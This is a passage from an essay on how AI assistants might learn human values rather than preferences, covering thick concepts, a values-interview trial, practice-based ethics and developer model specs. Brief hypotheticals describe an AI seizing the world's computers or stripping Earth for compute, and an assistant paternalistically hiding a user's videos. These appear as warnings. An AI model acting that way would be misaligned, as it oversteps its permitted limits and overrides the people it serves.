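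"Better" is a thin concept, since it evaluates an option without describing it. Honesty, helpfulness and friendship are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. They are harder to learn than a list of observable features. To judge whether Ruth helped her friend, for example, we have to work out what he was trying to do and whether she made it easier. Other values, such as keeping promises, depend on the past. A standard reward function depends only on the present state and action, so it can't distinguish a shift Ruth promised to cover from one she didn't, unless a designer includes the promise in the state.

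People also face options they can't rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and one with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither to the other and still not be indifferent. A slightly higher income in one country may not settle her choice, whereas it would if she were indifferent.

To allow for all this, they propose modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. On an ordinary Friday, Ruth first evaluates dinner and overtime separately by each concept that matters to her. Suppose dinner scores 8 for friendship and 0 for money, while overtime scores 0 for friendship and 6 for money. She then commensurates the scores, which means putting them on a common scale as far as she can. She may have no exact weight for friendship. Suppose any weight from 0.3 to 0.6 seems reasonable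 to her, with the rest going to money:

| Situation | Friendship has weight 0.3 | Friendship has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Friday | Dinner 2.4, overtime 4.2 | Dinner 4.8, overtime 2.4 |
| Small bonus raises overtime's money score to 6.5 | Dinner 2.4, overtime 4.55 | Dinner 4.8, overtime 2.6 |
| Friend has just lost his job, so dinner's friendship score is 15 | Dinner 4.5, overtime 4.2 | Dinner 9, overtime 2.4 |

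On the ordinary Friday, whether dinner comes out ahead depends on the weight, so Ruth has no settled preference. The bonus doesn't give her one, which shows that she isn't merely indifferent. When her friend has lost his job, dinner comes out ahead on every weight she finds reasonable. In the last stage, she decides by following her ranking if she has one. Otherwise she has to choose without one, perhaps by resolving to be someone who keeps Fridays for her friends.

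The middle stage can also do without a common scale. If a stranger offers Ruth £10,000 to give up her friend, she may refuse to compare the money with the friendship, as Raz thought a friend would.

Economists often object that gaps in someone's preferences leave her open to exploitation. Suppose Ruth has the shift with the bonus. Since she doesn't prefer it to dinner, she might swap it for dinner, and then swap dinner for the same shift without the bonus, losing the bonus and getting nothing in return. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

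A machine could try to infer all three stages from people's decisions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. They suggest also using what language models have learned about evaluative words from human writing. This could help a machine learn what people mean by "loyal", though not how much loyalty matters to Ruth on a particular Friday. The three-stage model's main weakness is that it has more hidden parts than a utility function. If Ruth goes to dinner, she may think the evening is especially important to the friendship, or she may give friendship a high weight in general. Behaviour is already insufficient to determine a single reward function, and it is even less adequate for determining several scores and a way of combining them.

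### Standards for a role

The "evaluate, commensurate, decide" account describes how people choose, but doesn't by itself imply what a machine should do for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A single score may be good enough for a narrow role. People readily trade cost against comfort when they plan a journey, for example, so a travel planner can learn how they make that trade-off. A general assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life for years needs a broader standard, for which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good assistant.

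Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what Ruth wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the choice to her. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them change without manipulating her. It also considers other people. If Martin asked it to help him hide his changes to the rota, it could refuse, however much he wanted the sleep. On a preferentist view, the developer would have to justify that refusal by finding someone else's preference that outweighed Martin's.

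Developers could train a system by asking people whether its behaviour meets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many already do. When a company pays people to compare two answers from a chatbot, it usually asks which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would enjoy more. A rater who picks the more truthful answer is judging how good it is as an answer. On this account, the method works partly because it isn't really learning anyone's preferences, and the usual description of it as preference learning is wrong.

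The proposal leaves much of the standard up to whoever defines the role. A shop might define a good shopping assistant as one that serves the shop's interests over the customer's. Even a well-meant standard may not settle how to respond to Ruth's request about the videos, since a good assistant should allow her values to grow but shouldn't have manipulated them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

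### Giving values a structure

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) try to specify more precisely what a machine should record. They reject preferences because preferences don't include reasons. A ranking can show that Ruth puts honesty above tact, but not that she values honesty because it lets people trust each other. If one group ranks free speech above moderating harmful posts and another ranks them the other way round, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, even though each group may have arguments that the other could answer.

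They also reject writing values down in ordinary language and leaving a model to interpret them. Suppose a developer instructs a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three are helpful in some sense, and the instruction doesn't specify which sense matters. People can also fill a list of values with political slogans, because nothing in the format excludes them.

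Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without listing the values people should have. They compare this to grammar, which limits how we build sentences but not what we talk about. One possible restriction is to accept only criteria that people regard as part of living well, rather than as a means to something else. Another is to require that a community actually practises a norm, and a third is to require that a value proves useful from many points of view. A model could also record when one value improves on another. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to think in terms of respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first.

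Edelman and colleagues want companies and governments to use such models too, because an institution can lose sight of what people value even if its software works as intended. Ruth wants to feel connected to her friends. A social media company may measure this as engagement, and report it to its managers as daily active users and to its investors as quarterly revenue. Each figure is easier to measure than the one before and has less to do with friendship. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

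### Interviewing people about their values

One of those implementations is a trial with 500 Americans, described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). The paper defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that aren't merely instrumental. For example, when you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, whether it's quiet enough for a proper conversation could count as a value, but whether it's open could not, because that criterion is merely instrumental.

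The participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. The trial worked as follows:

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT. They came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
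2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider when it replied. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves, or about someone they admired, and what that person would pay attention to.
3. The chatbot summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
4. Participants read short stories, also by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another. They judged whether the person had become wiser.

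Klingefjord and colleagues linked two values when most participants agreed that one was wiser than the other in a given context. After merging duplicates, they had a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, which scores a value higher when people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, the support for A also counts in favour of D.

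This may let a minority's experience count without anyone choosing experts in advance. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, appearing in 22 per cent. As they added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they counted votes instead. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

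Of the participants, 97 per cent ended up with a values card, and 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well. When participants saw their value placed between one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. They endorsed values from a different question about as often as values from their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the time, respectively). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It may also mean that some cards were so agreeable that people would endorse them in almost any context.

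The judgements of wisdom are the weakest part of the evidence. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so people may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that this could bias the results and that more work is needed to measure the effect. They had also not yet trained a model on the graph. The trial therefore shows that people liked the process and its results, but it does not show that an assistant based on them would give better advice.

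### Practices instead of goals

All these methods could still produce a list of things for a machine to bring about. In his 2026 essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer argues that this is the wrong way to think about what people value. Drawing on MacIntyre, he suggests that rational people act within practices, such as mathematics, art and friendship, which have their own standards of doing well. Friends talk openly to become closer, but talking openly is also part of being close, so it would be misleading to call it either a means to friendship or a goal that friendship serves.

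Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, not by bribing referees, even if bribes would get more true theorems accepted. Similarly, someone who cares about friendship promotes it by being a good friend, and wouldn't betray one friend to create several new friendships. On the view that value is only to be promoted, Hurka needed a separate constraint against lying to or cheating a friend for such a purpose. Grietzer makes that restriction part of valuing friendship.

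He also gives a rule that a machine could follow. It scores each action for how honest it is, say, and adds a second score for how honest the machine can expect its later actions to be. Both scores have an upper limit, and the second limit is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 4, and Ruth asks her assistant whether she was wrong to forget her friend's birthday:

- A blunt answer scores 9 for honesty and 1 for its effect on later honesty, for a total of 10.
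- A gentler answer leaves out a minor criticism but makes her more willing to have frank conversations with the assistant. It scores 8 + 3 = 11.
- A lie that would somehow secure a very long future of honest conversations scores 1 + 4 = 5.

The assistant gives the gentler answer. If it simply maximised the total amount of honesty, a sufficiently long future would justify the lie.

This works only if acting on a value usually promotes it. If kind people almost always made others less kind, an agent that insisted on promoting kindness only in kind ways would achieve very little. Grietzer thinks that kindness, honesty and most established practices meet this condition in ordinary circumstances, but he admits that there are exceptions. For example, if a billionaire offered to give mathematics a hundred billion dollars if a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the mathematician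 could help mathematics most by doing that dull arithmetic.

A harder problem is deciding where a practice ends. A mathematician who buys a pen is arguably still doing mathematics, but an AI mathematician that seizes the world's computers to work on a proof has gone far beyond it. Grietzer imagines an AI marriage counsellor on Mars that serves one couple well and strips the Earth for computing power to serve them better. He answers that virtues such as kindness and honesty should govern every practice, including the work of supporting others. This is plausible, but it means that most of the safety comes from the virtues and not from the idea of a practice. Developers would also need a way to train an AI to have these virtues. Grietzer suggests starting with a language model that scores actions for kindness, and replacing it with versions that human experts judge to be closer to the concept.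 He doesn't report an experiment, and the experts would be making much the same kind of comparisons that developers already collect.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", still relies on preferences, but on those of an idealized humanity. Under the proposal, an AI system should do what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished we were and had grown up farther together. It should rely on these wishes only where they agree with one another. The proposal extends Harsanyi's informed preferences from one person to humanity, and includes changes in character and shared history as well as better information.

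The machine would work from whatever it could learn about people and a simulation of how they would develop. Klingefjord and colleagues object that nobody has explained how to do this and that the approach treats people as black boxes. If the machine concluded that a wiser Ruth would give up her friend, she could not check its reasoning, whereas she can at least read a values card and reject it.

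There is also no neutral way to choose the process. Ruth might care more about art after ten years of study, or more about her friends after ten years of illness. Neither future self is simply a better-informed version of her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about genuine changes in values, which no fact or argument requires. Whoever designs the extrapolation has to decide which changes count as growing wiser. Even if everyone agreed on that, Scanlon's objection to idealised desires would remain, because the wiser Ruth would presumably want things for reasons that an assistant could consider directly.

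### What developers say they are aiming at

Developers have started to describe their aims in terms of values as well as instructions. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company organised the revised Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

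Faithfulness to human intent comes first among the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social and professional norms. These values resemble Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards for a good assistant, though OpenAI now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

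Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is more specific about wellbeing and reliance. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. Claude can give someone emotional support while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. It counts flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful, but also warns against moralising and paternalism. A chatbot that met this standard would keep Peter company and help him look for friends.

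These documents are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). When it released an earlier version, OpenAI published some early results on how closely its models followed the principles. Such tests are useful, but a model could follow a principle perfectly without making anyone's life better. We would need to study users to find out whether it improved their lives.

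Edelman and colleagues' objection to values written as text also applies to OpenAI's revised Model Spec. The Spec has rules for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, but a model still has to interpret words such as "care". Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

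### Who decides what is good for someone?

If an assistant is to serve values and not just preferences, someone has to decide what those values are. OpenAI writes its own Spec. In the interview trial, the participants supplied the values, but the researchers decided what form a value could take, and that choice wasn't neutral. Someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" and ends with a card about listening compassionately may be glad to have thought about how to treat a frightened girl, but the card leaves out their belief about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants who started with ideological answers felt just as well represented as the others. This fairly answers the suspicion that the process cheated them, but agreement about how to advise someone doesn't settle what is right.

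Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by a system should negotiate its standards. Adding up preferences can go wrong even when everyone answers sincerely. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that wrote copyrighted stories, and most raters might fail to notice an insult aimed at a minority. A negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto and give more weight to the people an insult would hurt. It also requires less agreement than a common ranking of everything that could happen, since people can agree that self-driving cars should obey traffic rules without agreeing about the good life.

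If people don't reach agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that they could use separate systems where this does little harm to others, and that elsewhere a machine could follow the standards people would agree to. But working out what people would agree to raises the same difficulty as working out what they would want. Bargaining also favours the strong, as it did in Gauthier's theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore lean towards the stricter requirement that standards be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. This protects the weak better, but it relies on a judgement about what is reasonable, so the dispute over values remains.

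The risk of paternalism seems greatest if some things are good for people whether or not they want them. An assistant that thought friendship was good for Ruth might hide her videos and keep inviting her friend to dinner. But even if friendship is good for Ruth, it doesn't follow that the assistant may decide for her. Her friend may be sure that she is wasting her evenings, and tell her so, without thinking he is entitled to lock her phone. OpenAI made a similar distinction before the October revision. It said that benefiting humanity was the company's own goal, not one it wanted its models to pursue autonomously, citing respect for people's autonomy and intellectual freedom.

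Preference-based systems face the same risk. One that serves Ruth's informed or extrapolated preferences can override what she asks for on the grounds that she really wants something else. This may be worse than open disagreement, because it is harder for her to object to. An assistant could instead express a view about her good without enforcing it. When she asks it to remove the limit on videos, it could remind her why she set the limit, mention how her evenings have changed, and then do as she asks.

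This answer is less complete when there is no request to obey. An assistant has to put something at the top of the screen, and whatever it chooses will influence what Ruth does. It can't avoid this by being neutral, but it can let her see and change the values it uses. That is easier if she can read them, which is one practical advantage of a values card over a long list of scores.

### Are these values just preferences under another name?

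A defender of preferences can point out that every method depends on what people choose, say or approve of. The "not merely instrumental" criteria in the interview trial closely resemble basic wants. When most participants judge that one value is wiser than another, they are ranking the two by considered judgement, which is what Harsanyi meant by a preference.

This is largely right about the evidence, since an interview answer is also behaviour, and inferring what people want from it has the same limits. But evidence for a value needn't be the value itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves treat preferences as useful information about people's values. When someone is mistaken, their preferences can conflict with their values. If Ruth says that being a good friend matters to her, she has given us a standard she may fail to meet, and we can show her that flattering her friend didn't help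 him. If she says only that she prefers flattering him, we can correct her beliefs about its effects, but we have no standard for judging the preference until we know what she wanted to achieve by it.

The defender can reply by making the preference model richer. A utility function may depend on whole histories, so it can reflect promises, loyalty and sincerity. We can represent gaps in Ruth's preferences with a set of utility functions, counting her as preferring A to B only if every function gives A the higher number. The weights from 0.3 to 0.6 worked this way. Even Grietzer grants that we could describe an agent who follows a practice as maximising expected utility, though he thinks the function would look unnatural. Mathematics therefore doesn't rule out a preference model that represents all of these things.

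Edelman and colleagues answer that such a model succeeds by relying on ideas from outside it. Theorists who exclude choices made under addiction need an idea of when a choice is really someone's own, and those who appeal to full information need to know which information matters. Even deciding what to ask requires a prior idea of values. To find out whether Ruth has integrity, we might ask what she would do if a promise became hard to keep, or if the truth would hurt someone. We pick these questions out of infinitely many because we already know what integrity is.

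That seems correct, but it shows only that a good preference model needs thick concepts, and a model with those concepts can still be a preference model. Part of the remaining disagreement could be tested by training one assistant on detailed comparisons and another on values cards from the same people, then seeing which better predicts what those people endorse in unfamiliar situations. The interview trial didn't include this test. If the richer preference model did just as well, a developer would have little reason to care whether it was called a model of preferences or of values.

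The difference would still matter if Ruth took the pill that removes her desire for friends. Even a rich, up-to-date model of her preferences would then give her assistant no reason, for her sake, to mention her old friend again. An assistant that had learned what friendship is and why people think it is worth having could still remind her of his birthday and let her decide whether to call.
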